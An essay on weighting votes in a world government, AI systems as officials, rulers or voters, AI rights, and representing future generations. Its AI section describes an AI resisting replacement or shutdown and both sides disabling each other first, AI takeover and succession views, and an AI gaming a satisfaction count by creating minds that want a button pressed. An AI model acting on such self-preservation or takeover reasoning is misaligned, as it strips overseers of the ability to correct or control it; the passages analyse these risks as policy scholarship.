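The United Nations General Assembly gives each state one vote, so its 97 smallest members could outvote the other 96 even though they have less than 5% of the world's population. Strict proportionality has the opposite fault of giving small countries too little power. In a parliament of 1,000 seats, each member would represent about 8.2 million people. A country of 1.4 billion people would have about 170 seats, while a country with far fewer than 8.2 million would have to share a member with its neighbours.

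Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and mathematician, proposed a compromise in 1946. He wanted each country's votes to be in proportion to the square root of its population, which would give the large country about 37 votes for each one of the small country's (√1,400). His aim was to give every citizen the same chance of affecting the council's decision. If a country has n voters, each equally likely to vote yes or no, and its delegate follows the majority, one citizen's influence on the council is about

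(the country's votes) × √(2 / (πn))

The second part is the chance that one citizen's vote decides the country's position, which is about 1 in 1,250 in the small country and 1 in 47,000 in the large one. A citizen of the small country is therefore about 37 times as likely to cast the deciding vote at home. The square-root rule cancels this out by giving the large country 37 times as many votes. The table assumes that a country's influence in the council is proportional to its votes, which is roughly true if no country is too large.

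| Rule | Votes of the large country for each vote of the small one | Influence of a citizen of the large country, compared with one of the small |
|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | 1 | About 1/37 |
| Square root of population | About 37 | Equal |
| In proportion to population | 1,400 | About 37 times as great |

But real voters don't toss coins, and the case for Penrose's square-root rule depends on how independently people within a country vote. If nobody knows how popular a proposal is, a voter's chance of casting the deciding vote is inversely proportional to the number of voters, as in the earlier example of a world referendum. That chance is then 1,400 times as high in the small country as in the large one, so citizens have equal influence if countries get votes in proportion to their populations. Under the square-root rule, a citizen of the small country would have 37 times as much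 influence as a citizen of the large one.

A world referendum would need none of these weights, because each person's vote would be counted directly. The weights matter when one delegate casts a whole country's vote, but they can't help citizens who never chose that delegate, since a dictator with 37 votes would still use them for himself. Only about half of all states are democracies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

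How countries are weighted can decide the result. *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (Ghassim and Pauli, 2024) reports a survey of people in 17 countries. When the question gave no details about the world government, 52% opposed it with every country weighted equally, but 58% supported it with countries weighted by population. Together, China and India have 12% of the total weight under the first method and 67% under the second. Under Penrose's rule they would have about 36%.

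Most European Union laws need the support of at least 55% of member governments, which must together represent at least 65% of the population. A world council could use the same rule, so that neither many small states nor a few large ones could pass laws alone. But it would also pass fewer laws, and would reject some that most people wanted.

### Minorities and strong feelings

No way of weighting votes helps a permanent minority, such as 40% of the world facing a bloc of 60%. Equal votes also ignore how much people care, so sixty people who would slightly prefer a dam can outvote forty who would lose their homes to it.

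Thomas Christiano thinks unequal stakes are a special problem for global democracy. He thinks equal votes are fair when people have roughly equal stakes over many decisions. Citizens of one country usually do, but people in the Maldives have far more at stake in climate policy than people in Britain. Valentini would give people a say in proportion to their stakes. People will disagree about who has the most at stake, but she thinks some cases are clear. She also points out that anyone who defends equal votes on Christiano's grounds has to judge whether stakes are roughly equal.

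One remedy is to require more than a simple majority. If a law needs two thirds of the votes, the bloc with 60% also needs a sixth of the minority. But this rule favours whatever happens when no law passes. If a world parliament needed two thirds to restrict claims on distant galaxies, the owners of the fastest probes would need only slightly more than a third of the votes to keep taking them.

A constitution could also put some decisions beyond any vote. Valentini gives slavery and murder as examples, because neither is compatible with equal respect for everyone. Constitutional rights would stop a majority from banning a minority's religion, but the minority could still lose every vote on taxes, defence and spending. Judges would also gain power, since they would decide what the rights meant.

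### Paying for extra votes

Quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl and others developed, lets people show how much they care about a question by buying votes on it. The price in dollars is the square of the number of votes, so one vote costs $1, two cost $4 and three cost $9. At a flat price, anyone who thought a vote was worth more than it cost would keep buying. Because each extra vote costs more than the last, people instead stop at a number of votes roughly in proportion to how much they would pay to win.

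Suppose ten people vote on a project. Six would each pay $200 to have it, and four would each pay $800 to stop it. The project would win an ordinary vote by 6 to 4, although it would do $3,200 of harm for $1,200 of benefit. Now suppose they use quadratic voting, and everyone thinks each extra vote raises their side's chance of winning by one percentage point. A vote is then worth $2 to a supporter and $8 to an opponent. A supporter buys one vote, because a second would cost another $3. An opponent buys four, because the fourth costs another $7 and a fifth would cost another $9.

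| | People | Votes each | Cost each | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | 6 | 1 | $1 | 6 |
| Against | 4 | 4 | $16 | 16 |

The project loses by 16 to 6. The voters have paid $70 altogether, which the organisers could share equally, returning $7 to each person.

Unequal wealth can reverse this result. Suppose one of the six supporters is so rich that a dollar means a twentieth as much to him as to the others. He cares about the project no more than they do, but he would pay $4,000 for it, while each of them would pay $200. A vote is worth $40 to him, so he buys 20 votes for $400. The project now wins by 25 to 16. The opponents get back about $47 each, far less than the $800 each would have paid to stop it.

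An auction would have the same problem. If each side bid everything its members would pay, the opponents would win the original contest by $3,200 to $1,200. They could compensate each supporter with $200 and still be better off. But with the rich supporter, the supporters would win by $5,000 to $3,200.

Quadratic voting limits the power of wealth much better than an auction does when people spend all they have. Suppose one person with $1 trillion opposes a million people with $10,000 each. In an auction, the one person can outbid the others combined by 100 to 1. Under quadratic voting, the one person can buy a million votes, while the million people can buy 100 votes each, or 100 million in total.

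Giving everyone the same number of credits, which they can spend only on voting, removes the advantage of wealth. In 2019, Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used this method to decide which bills to fund first, giving each member 100 tokens. Equal credits can show which issues matter most to a person, but not whether one person cares more than another about politics overall.

Quadratic voting also rewards a person who pretends to be many. One person needs 400 credits to cast twenty votes, but twenty people casting one vote each need only 20 credits in total. Someone who could bribe others to vote, or invent voters, would therefore need far fewer credits. To prevent this, the system would need a reliable list of who counts as a separate person, which would be difficult to make if minds could copy themselves.

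Auctions work best for things that people can divide. If star systems were sold in an auction like Dworkin's, where everyone has an equal budget, a group with 40% of the budgets would get a large share of the stars instead of losing every vote about them. But a rule such as a ban on superweapons protects people only if everyone obeys it, so a world authority couldn't sell one community an exemption. The world would need to make a single decision about such rules.

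### How much support there is

Ghassim and Pauli surveyed more than 42,000 people between 2017 and 2021. They gave randomly chosen groups different descriptions of a world government, so differences in support between the groups must come from the descriptions. One described a democratic government, with people worldwide represented through "free and fair elections or other ways of citizen participation". Another described a government with the right and power to deal with global issues such as climate change, world poverty and international peace, while national governments kept control of everything else.

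| Description | Support, countries counted equally | Support, countries counted by population |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Limited to global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues | 69% | 72% |

People in populous, poor, less free and less powerful countries tended to be more supportive. In the United States, no version won a majority, and 31% of respondents skipped the question, compared with 1% or less in nearly every other country.

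A newer and larger survey found less support. Nira Data asked over 117,000 people in 101 countries in September 2025 whether they would support or oppose a "citizen-elected World Parliament to handle global issues". According to Democracy Without Borders' *Global Public Opinion on a World Parliament* (2026), 40% were in favour, 27% were against and 33% were neutral. Ghassim and Pauli offered no neutral answer, which explains part of the gap. About 60% of people who took a side in the newer survey were in favour.

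Supporters outnumbered opponents in 85 of the 101 countries. Supporters led by 38 percentage points in Turkey, while opponents led by 8 points in the United States, 10 in the United Kingdom and 11 in Austria. All 16 countries where opponents led are classified as free. People with below-average incomes favoured the idea by 23 points, and those with above-average incomes opposed it by 18. Democracy Without Borders, which commissioned the survey and campaigns for a world parliament, suggests that people with little power are more open to the idea. This is a guess, because the survey didn't ask people for their reasons.

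Other surveys asked about particular voting rules. In a YouGov poll for the German Friedrich Ebert Foundation, more people approved of a world parliament than opposed it in 13 of 15 countries, according to the Global Governance Forum's *Public Support for a World Parliament is Surprisingly Strong and Widespread* (2023). WFM-Canada's *International Poll*, which appears to describe the same poll, reports that an average of 60% leaned toward a parliament that represented countries by their number of citizens. Global Government Forum's *Majority of citizens support development of global climate policy, study finds* (2025) reports that a majority across 20 countries supported a world assembly that would draft climate treaties, with one vote for every adult.

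People might say yes to such questions because their answers commit them to nothing. Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch (2025) tested this in *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies*, using a plan for a worldwide carbon price that would fund equal cash payments to everyone. Three quarters of the Europeans and half of the Americans they surveyed supported the plan even when they understood what it would cost them. Respondents also preferred political programmes that included it. This is good evidence that support for sharing money across borders is sincere, but weaker evidence that people would obey a world parliament that had voted against their country.

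Surveys find that Americans are among the least supportive of a world state. This is an obstacle to creating one voluntarily, because the United States has a great deal of power to give up and, under many forecasts, the best chance of building superintelligence first. Even if most people in the world wanted a global vote, they could go decades without getting one.

### What people have tried

In 2021 a group of researchers and campaigners held a Global Assembly on the climate crisis. They picked 100 places at random, giving densely populated areas a higher chance, and local organisations recruited candidates in each. A lottery then chose 100 members, who met online with interpreters. They presented a declaration at that year's United Nations climate conference in Glasgow. The assembly showed that people chosen by lot from all over the world can discuss a hard question and agree on a text.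 But governments had not promised to follow its advice, so people had little reason to manipulate it, and the assembly couldn't show how such a body would handle real power.

The European Parliament began in the 1950s as an assembly of national politicians who could do little more than give advice. Voters have elected it directly since 1979, and most European laws now need its approval as well as that of national governments. Campaigners for a United Nations Parliamentary Assembly hope it will gain power in the same way.

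The European Parliament's seats are a compromise between representing states equally and representing people equally. Germany has about 150 times as many inhabitants as Malta but only 16 times as many seats, 96 against 6. Penrose's rule would give a ratio of about 12. Valentini points out that members have usually voted with their party rather than their country. This eases the problem of permanent minorities, because a Maltese socialist who could never outvote the Germans can be on the winning side with German socialists.

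The Parliament is therefore some evidence that institutions can come before a common people and help to create one. But turnout fell from 62% in 1979 to 43% in 2014 before recovering to about 51% in 2019 and 2024. The Union also admits only democracies and has about 450 million people, many of them far richer than most people in the world. Its members can leave, and nobody tried to stop Britain by force when it left in 2020 after a referendum. A world government responsible for preventing the use of superweapons could hardly allow a country to leave and build them.

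## Whether AI systems should hold power

A world government would need a list of voters and would eventually have to decide whether to include any AI systems. An AI could take part in government as an official that carries out people's decisions, a ruler that decides on everyone's behalf, or a citizen with votes or property of its own.

An AI official has no independent power as long as people can overrule it, though whoever commands obedient officials might use them to seize power. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin and MacAskill discussed whether the safest AI would be a wholly obedient one with no goals of its own. Such an AI would have no reason to take over, and if it ever pursued a goal, its developers would know something had gone wrong. But AI learns from text written by people, who all have goals, so it might pick one up unpredictably. MacAskill suggested it might be safer to give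 it a mild goal from the start, such as keeping power widely shared. He thought only evidence could settle the question.

### Ruling on everyone's behalf

The best-known plan for an AI that rules for everyone is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) introduces it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred guesses box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him the box he asked for would not give him the diamond he wants.

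Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an AI would model each living person's mind and work out what that person would want if they knew more, had thought for longer, were more like the person they wish they were, and had grown up further alongside everyone else. It would act where those wishes agreed, and shut down safely if they didn't agree on anything.

Agreement here depends on how strong and settled people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. A strong, settled preference held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, and preventing something would take less agreement than making it happen. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that these rules should apply from the start, because a rule that requires compromise is hard to remove if people have to compromise on removing it. He meant CEV as a first step that could be replaced, in line with humanity's extrapolated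 wishes, by a constitution, a different AI or, eventually, direct voting.

He would include everyone alive and give the programmers no extra weight. To explain why, he imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask what advice they would give an atheist building the same AI. The atheist would never agree to follow the Qur'an, so the most they could ask is that he include the whole world, and they should follow that advice themselves. Including everyone also gives rival groups less reason to fight over who builds the AI.

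Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) guarantees nobody any rights. Yudkowsky acknowledged that if 80% of people would still be selfish after idealized reflection, they might exclude the other 20%, or let anyone with a computer create innocent minds and torture them. He refused to rule this out with a bill of rights, because he thought he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong. He considered appointing a "Last Judge" who would look at the outcome in advance and either approve it or stop the AI, which would give one person a veto over everyone's future.

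*Position* (2026) proposes the kind of fixed limits that Yudkowsky avoided. An AI would have to be honest, accurate and competent, and follow predictable rules, whatever people's extrapolated wishes turned out to be. These limits would stop it from deceiving people even if idealised humans approved of well-meant deception, whereas an AI that followed CEV would go ahead. The disagreement is over whether it is worse to give an AI a bad rule that nobody can remove or to let it carry out a cruel wish because no rule forbids it.

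Other critics doubt that people's wishes would agree. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) argues that people's moralities are particular to their cultures, with no hidden common goal for an AI to discover. *Positive Alignment* (2026) doesn't assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. If these critics are right, an AI that followed CEV faithfully would do very little, because it would act only where people's wishes agree.

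### Whose wishes to include

Programmers can't let the AI choose whose wishes count, because its answer would depend on whose views it had already included. Yudkowsky would start with living humans and let their extrapolated wishes decide whether to add others, such as chimpanzees. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, the philosopher Adrià Moret compares this to extrapolating only the wishes of the chief executive whose company built the AI. After enough reflection, the executive might care about everyone equally, but few people would want to depend on that.

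Moret thinks animals and digital minds would have even more to fear from a human-only version, because humans already make animals suffer on a huge scale for the taste of meat. He would include every being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, meaning able to have good or bad experiences.

Counting beings that don't exist yet would let the AI cheat. Suppose it had to satisfy as many as possible of the beings who exist after it acts. It could create a trillion minds that only want someone to press a red button, and then press it. This would satisfy 99% of all beings even if the AI ignored ten billion people. Moret would therefore count only the beings who exist when the AI makes a decision, so it could create the trillion minds only if the extrapolated wishes of existing beings supported this. But the new minds would count from then on, so one unwise decision could still transfer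 control permanently.

When a commenter worried that ants or dust mites would take over because there are so many of them, Moret replied that their extrapolated wishes would almost certainly differ from what they want now. If so, nobody could predict what they were agreeing to.

Moret isn't sure anyone should try his proposal. An AI that valued digital minds but misread their feelings might create vast numbers of them in misery. Opponents might also react in ways that left animals and digital minds worse off than under a human-only version of the plan.

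### Voters who can copy themselves

AI systems that vote for themselves would not need anyone to extrapolate their wishes, but they could outvote humans by copying themselves. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that software can make exact copies of itself as fast as someone can supply the hardware. If one digital mind's copies doubled in number every month, there would be about 17.2 billion of them after 34 months, enough to outvote a world of ten billion people.

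The main limit on copying would be the cost of computers. If each copy needed $1,000 of hardware, ten billion copies would cost $10 trillion, which no company today could afford. If each needed $1, a rich company could create a majority of the world's voters for about $10 billion.

A majority of digital minds could change tax laws and property rights, and even equal treatment could ruin humans. For example, a government that divided $100 trillion a year equally among ten billion humans would give each of them $10,000. If 990 billion digital minds joined them, each share would fall to $100 a year, which might be enough for a digital mind to live well but would leave a human to starve.

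*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom seem to conflate a single being that gains more from resources than any human could with a large group of ordinary beings whose claims add up. The distinction matters for dividing resources, but in an election with equal votes, only the size of the group matters.

### Keeping copies from deciding elections

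Shulman and Bostrom argue that a restriction on digital minds is easier to defend if people would accept it for themselves in the same situation. For example, if people could duplicate themselves, countries would probably change their constitutions so that nobody could win an election by making the most copies. One possible rule is that anyone who makes copies of themselves has to share a single vote with those copies.

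The table compares voting rules for a world with ten billion humans and a trillion digital minds, all copied from 10,000 originals.

| Rule | Humans' share of votes | Digital minds' share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| One vote for each mind | 1% | 99% |
| One vote for each original, shared with its copies | 99.9999% | 0.0001% |
| Half of all votes for humans | 50% | 50% |

Giving each lineage (an original AI and all its copies) one vote works well while the copies are nearly identical. But after decades of different experiences, they might have no more in common than human siblings, and in a lineage of a hundred million, each would have a hundred-millionth of a vote because it began as a copy. A company could also get around the rule by training slightly different minds and registering each as a new original.

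Governments could limit the copying of digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a machine that lets people turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes. Governments would surely step in, perhaps by issuing permits or requiring parents to set aside enough money to support each child. Similar rules for digital minds would require inspections of the world's computers. Slow growth would only postpone the problem, since a million digital minds increasing by 3% a year would outnumber ten billion people after about 312 years.

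A fixed share of votes for humans would protect them no matter how many digital minds there were. But if 10 billion humans held half the votes and a trillion digital minds held the other half, each human's vote would count as much as the votes of 100 digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether such privileges would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They suggest that two beings with the same abilities and experiences should have the same moral status, regardless of what their minds run on or how they came into existence.

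Dividing resources may be easier than dividing votes. Shulman and Bostrom consider giving 99.99% of resources to digital minds that are very good at turning them into wellbeing, and 0.01% to humans. For someone who wants as much wellbeing as possible, this would be almost as good as giving those minds everything. From an ordinary human point of view, it might be more than 90% as good as humans keeping everything, because 0.01% of the Sun's energy is more than 200,000 times what reaches Earth.

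The harder task is to make the division last when those with the larger share are more numerous and more capable. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold the division.

### Designing the voters

The same method would let a company or a ruler create supporters. If ten billion people split 51% to 49% over a proposal, the margin would be 200 million votes. Anyone who added more than 200 million digital voters to the losing side would reverse the result. Nobody would have to bribe or threaten these voters, because they would sincerely believe in the cause.

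Shulman and Bostrom see two differences between designing a digital mind and genetically engineering a child to be obedient. Programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, since there may be no natural default to leave alone. An engineered child might have deeper wishes that conflict with the engineered ones, whereas a digital mind might not. These differences make it easier to defend creating minds that care about humans, but they don't make the minds' votes independent of their designers.

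It is also unclear which AI systems have interests of their own. *Digital Minds* suggests that conscious kinds of AI might have little commercial value. But some researchers are trying to make AI more capable by giving it features associated with consciousness, such as a "global workspace" that shares information between parts of the system. Ladak (2023), in *What Would Qualify an Artificial Intelligence for Moral Standing?*, argues that consciousness may not be necessary for moral standing. He thinks every sentient AI should have moral standing, and that there is also a strong case for granting it to some AI systems that feel nothing but have preferences and goals.

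Moral standing alone doesn't give anyone a vote, since young children have it and can't vote. But Pettit's and Kolodny's objections to a benevolent ruler don't depend on whether the subjects are biological. If a digital mind understood the law as well as an adult human does, it would have the same complaint about living under rulers it couldn't influence, and the all-affected principle would give it a claim to a say.

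The strongest reason to delay giving AI systems the vote is that the decision may be irreversible. If people gave the vote to a trillion AI systems and then discovered that none of them felt anything, they would need the systems' votes to take it back. If people withheld the vote and later found that the systems were conscious, they could still extend it, though they might choose not to. Women and the poor usually won the vote by organising and protesting, so digital minds designed not to complain might never get it.

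Waiting could also cause irreversible harm. Shulman and Bostrom think owners might often delete "obsolete" minds and replace them with newer ones, so enormous numbers of minds could live and die between two human elections. Laws against cruelty and needless deletion could prevent much of this without giving any AI a vote.

### Trade without votes

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose rights for AI as a way to protect humans. They consider an artificial general intelligence whose goals partly differ from its owner's. A company would prefer to replace an AI that shares 40% of its goals with one that shares 80%. The first AI would have reason to resist, because it can't pursue its goals once the company shuts it down. Each side may do best by disabling the other first.

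The table illustrates their argument with invented payoffs for one side. The other side faces the same choice.

| This side's choice | Other side stays peaceful | Other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stay peaceful, with no trade | 50 | 0 |
| Stay peaceful and trade | 80 | 0 |
| Attack | 70 | 20 |

Without trade, attacking is better whatever the other side does, so both attack and each gets 20 instead of the 50 it would get from peace. If trade adds 30 to each side's payoff from peace, neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner. Peace still requires each side to expect it from the other, because attacking remains the better response to an attack.

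Giving an AI only the right not to be shut down would not have the same effect, because it mostly moves benefits from humans to the AI. If the right raised the AI's payoff from peace to 60 and lowered the humans' to 40, both would still prefer to attack for a payoff of 70. Humans also couldn't credibly promise to respect the right as AI grew more powerful.

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. For example, an AI could sell a cure for a cancer in return for computing power to use as it liked. No court could enforce a contract not to destroy humanity, since no one would be left to bring the case, but billions of ordinary bargains would give both sides something to lose. Companies already have all these rights but cannot vote. An essay published by the Future of Life Institute argues that legal personhood requires at least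 the ability to sue and be sued, and that lawmakers could decide on most other rights one at a time.

An AI's attitude to risk would also affect whether it preferred a deal. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of seizing all the world's resources and would otherwise get nothing. If it cares only about the average result, it will accept no less than a guaranteed 30% share. If it values resources by their square root, so that each extra unit matters less, a guaranteed 10% is enough, because √0.1 is about 0.32 and the gamble is worth only 0.3. For this reason, MacAskill suggested on the podcast that developers try to make AI risk-averse.

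All this depends on humans having something to sell. In the table, if trade added less than 20, attacking would again be the better choice. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could still find work after AI surpassed them at everything, because AI might be too valuable elsewhere to spend its time on some tasks. But that work might not pay enough to live on. Shulman and Bostrom warn that if digital minds multiply until their wages barely cover the cost of running them, humans may be unable to survive on the same pay.

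AI systems could also turn property into power. If they owned 1% of all wealth, and theirs grew by 10% a year while everyone else's grew by 3%, they would own more than half after about 70 years. Even without voting, they could then fund campaigns and buy land and companies. Human owners who feared this might tax AI wealth heavily, but that would make peace less valuable to AI systems.

### Human values or worthy successors

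Some people would welcome AI systems eventually taking over from humanity. The roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants in *Mind Children* (1988). Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the training method called reinforcement learning, argues that succession to AI is inevitable and that people should prepare for it without fear. Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research firm, uses the term "worthy successor" for an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would want it, rather than humanity, to decide the future.

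The case for a successor is strongest if digital minds can have much better lives than people, and Shulman and Bostrom describe several ways this might happen. The energy that keeps one human alive for a month might support ten digital minds for a year. Evolution may also have made human pain more intense than pleasure, because a few moments in a fire can end a person's chance of having children, while no single meal matters nearly as much. Engineers could create minds whose pleasures were as intense as the worst human pain. On a simple utilitarian view, people should then hand over everything, even if humanity died out. Most other moral views reject that, and the 99.99% split would achieve nearly as much without requiring people to give up everything.

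Yudkowsky, by contrast, wanted to keep humankind in charge of its own destiny. He warned that an AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Such an AI could be far more intelligent than any human and still create nothing of value.

But Yudkowsky would base the choice of whether humans stay as they are on humanity's extrapolated wishes. After reflection, people might decide to extend citizenship to digital minds, or even to step aside for them. A believer in worthy successors could object that humans are biased judges of their own replacement. That is a fair point, but the companies building the successor would be biased too, and leaving the choice to them would give far fewer people a say.

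Faggella wants a worthy successor to be conscious and able to keep developing new forms of value. Nobody has a reliable test for either. Even a good test could approve more unworthy designs than worthy ones if worthy ones were rare. If one AI design in 100 were worthy, and a test approved 90% of worthy designs and 5% of unworthy ones, only about 15% of the approved designs would be worthy. People could check the results with other methods, but only before giving up control.

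### Law, opinion and company policy

Lawmakers have mostly moved to rule out legal personhood for AI. A 2024 Utah law forbids the state's public bodies from granting legal personhood to AI, animals, plants, land or weather. In 2025, an Ohio legislator introduced a bill that would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from owning property, running companies or marrying. Oklahoma legislators proposed a ban on AI personhood in 2026. A US appeals court held in 2025 that an AI can't be an author under copyright law.

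One practical reason for such rules is to keep humans responsible. If an AI were a legal person with $100 to its name, its maker could try to make anyone it harmed sue the AI instead. But a complete ban would also prevent the contracts that Salib and Goldstein recommend. Lawmakers could address both concerns by giving AI systems a few specific rights while making their developers pay for damage the systems couldn't cover. Later legislatures can also repeal these bans, but taking votes away from AI systems would be much harder.

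The American public is divided about rights for digital minds and wary of creating them. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey of American adults, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, but 69% supported banning its development. About one in five thought some AI systems were already sentient. In a 2024 survey, the median estimate of the chance of AI with subjective experience by 2034 was 25% among AI researchers and 30% among the American public. People's views could change quickly as they spend more time with AI that talks like a person.

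Developers disagree about whether AI might deserve moral concern. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued in 2025 that companies should build AI for people and avoid making it seem like a person. He worried that people would believe the illusion and start campaigning for AI rights and citizenship. Anthropic says it is uncertain whether its Claude models have moral status. In 2025 it let some of them end abusive conversations and promised to preserve the weights of models it had released.

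Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's published position would give AI systems a share of power now. Under OpenAI's rules, its models should not pursue self-preservation or gather resources as goals of their own. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic urges extreme caution about giving AI high-stakes power that people might be unable to take back, and says it wants to avoid such decisions for now where possible. But people could also give up that power gradually, without anyone deciding to, as Kulveit and colleagues warned.

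## Representing future generations and animals

People not yet born cannot argue for a share of power, trade for it, or stop working until they get it, though AI systems could. They may also far outnumber everyone alive today. John and MacAskill (2021) point out in *Longtermist Institutional Reform* that even if humanity lasts only as long as a typical species, it has hundreds of thousands of years ahead of it.

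Present people can give future people power only by appointing a trustee to speak for them now or by leaving decisions open for them to make later.

### The dead hand

In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789), Jefferson argued that one generation has no right to bind another, because the earth belongs to the living "in usufruct", meaning that they may use it but can't claim it after they die. He thought a law or a public debt should therefore last only until most of the adults who agreed to it are dead. He calculated from French mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any time would die within 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this to 19 years and concluded that every law and constitution should expire after that.

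Jefferson imagined Louis XV's generation borrowing from the bankers of Genoa to "eat, drink, and be merry" and leaving its successors to pay. The French would pay no interest for 19 years, then 12.5% of the loan every year forever. The bankers would lose almost nothing by waiting, because at 5% interest a debt of 100 grows to about 253 in 19 years, and 5% of 253 is about 12.6.

One objection to making laws expire is that later generations can already repeal any law they dislike. Jefferson replied that factions, bribery and unequal representation often stop a majority from getting its way. If laws expire, supporters have to win again to keep a law, instead of opponents having to win to repeal it.

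In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (1790), Madison answered that the living also inherit what the dead built, so they can fairly inherit some of the debts, such as those from a war against an invader, which may benefit people born long afterwards. He thought it enough that later generations didn't owe more than they had received. He also feared that if all laws expired together, people would fight over property and have little reason to invest as the date approached. In his view, people tacitly accept existing laws unless they object. Without this tacit consent, each person who came of age would have to agree to majority rule before a majority could bind them.

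Jefferson's rule would also work badly if people stopped ageing. Most of the people who made a law might never die, so the law might never expire, even if people born later greatly outnumbered them.

Some binding rules give later generations more choice. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy, which protects future voters from a government that wants to end elections. The United States Constitution forbids taking away a state's equal vote in the Senate without its consent. This preserves a bargain from 1787 that now gives Wyoming's about 600,000 people as many senators as California's 39 million. Jefferson's objection applies much more strongly to the American rule than to the German one.

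### Deciding who will exist

Present people decide both what future people inherit and who those people will be. Suppose a government can either use up a resource or conserve it. Its choice changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a few generations the two policies would produce entirely different populations. If the government uses up the resource, people born later may be poor, but they can't say that conservation would have made them richer, because under that policy they would never have existed. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

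A trustee for future generations, unlike a lawyer with a particular client, has no fixed group to represent. If the trustee represented everyone who could possibly exist, trillions of possible people might outvote the living on every question, always voting for the policy that would create the most people. If the trustee represented only those who will exist, the trustee's own decisions would help determine who those people are.

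A more modest trustee could protect what almost anyone would need, such as a habitable planet and the freedom to change the laws. Later approval would be a poor test of the trustee's work, because present people might shape their descendants, or future digital minds, to approve of whatever they inherited.

### Commissioners and committees

In 2008 Hungary's parliament appointed a commissioner for future generations who could investigate environmental complaints and take authorities to court. In 2012 a new government merged the office into that of a general ombudsman, leaving a deputy with weaker powers. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001 who could delay bills by asking for time to comment on them. Parliament did not replace him when his term ended in 2006, and it later abolished the post.

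John and MacAskill take these cases as a sign that offices with a veto or similar power are currently too partisan to survive an election. Two cases are little evidence, but they show the basic weakness of a trustee for the unborn. Politicians can close an office that obstructs them, and the people it protects can't object.

Wales has kept its commissioner for longer. A 2015 law requires public bodies, such as councils and health boards, to consider the long-term effects of what they do. The commissioner can review their work and make recommendations. The bodies must respond publicly, but they can reject a recommendation if they give reasons.

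In 2019 the Welsh government cancelled a motorway near Newport that the future generations commissioner had opposed. The first minister cited the cost, at least £1.4 billion, as well as the environmental damage, so the government might have cancelled it even without the commissioner's opposition. In the same year, a High Court judge refused to let campaigners use Wales's future generations law to challenge a school closure, because the duties in the law were too vague and general. The Auditor General for Wales checks whether public bodies follow the law. But Welsh ministers appoint the commissioner and fund the office, so the commissioner depends on the government the office is supposed to criticise.

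Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993. The government sends it a report on long-term questions once every parliamentary term, and the committee replies. Its 17 members are elected politicians, so only today's voters can punish them for neglecting the future.

The United Nations adopted a Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024. Governments promised to take later generations into account, but the declaration isn't legally binding and doesn't give any trustee power over governments. The General Assembly plans to review progress in the session that begins in September 2028.

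### Information, advice and liability

John and MacAskill give three kinds of reasons why governments neglect the future. Politicians know little about it, they care more about people alive now, and elections every two to five years reward quick results. Each reform they propose addresses more than one of these causes.

Government research offices could give politicians better information, and publishing it could expose those who ignored the future to public disapproval. The US Office of Technology Assessment produced about 750 studies between 1972 and 1995, and one analysis found that its work on synthetic fuels helped save about $60 billion. Congress closed it anyway, so even an office that only gives advice may not be safe from closure. To make such offices more independent, John and MacAskill suggest letting professional associations choose the researchers and requiring legislators to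 read and answer their reports. Other experts could then check the research, though they couldn't make politicians follow it.

Governments could also be required to publish a "posterity impact statement" for any bill with significant effects beyond the next two to four years. A British bill introduced in the House of Lords would have required public bodies to assess effects at least 25 years ahead, but it didn't become law. John and MacAskill want the statements to cover effects however far ahead they fall, without giving them less weight just because they happen later. At a discount rate of 2% a year, a death in 200 years would count for about a fiftieth of a death today. Opposition parties could attack a misleading statement, and lawmakers might have to pay an insurance premium against the harm they expected to cause. But basing the premium on their own forecast would give them an incentive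 to underestimate the harm.

John and MacAskill propose a permanent "futures assembly" to counter election pressures and politicians' lack of concern for later generations. It would have 50 to 250 citizens, chosen by lot and paid about as much as legislators, who would serve for about two years and advise the government on behalf of future generations. Members wouldn't need to win elections or raise money. The proposal is modeled on Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, whose work led to the referendum that removed the country's constitutional ban on abortion.

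The Irish case shows that a government will sometimes act on an assembly's advice. It is weaker evidence that citizens would represent future people faithfully, because Irish voters could vote on the abortion proposal themselves, whereas future people couldn't overrule an assembly that misjudged their interests. The main check on the assembly would be public scrutiny, which only people alive at the time could provide.

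### A house for the future

John and MacAskill's most ambitious proposal, which they call speculative, is an upper house that works only for future generations. Most members would be citizens chosen by lot, perhaps with some experts. Every bill would have to pass both houses, so neither present nor future interests could dominate. A constitution would protect the basic rights of both groups.

To keep the upper house accountable, its members would have to justify their decisions against long-term targets, which an independent research body would help set. Their pensions would depend on how well things had gone several decades later. The upper house of that time could decide the amount, knowing that a later house would judge its decision in turn. Every house would therefore have a reason to care about the next.

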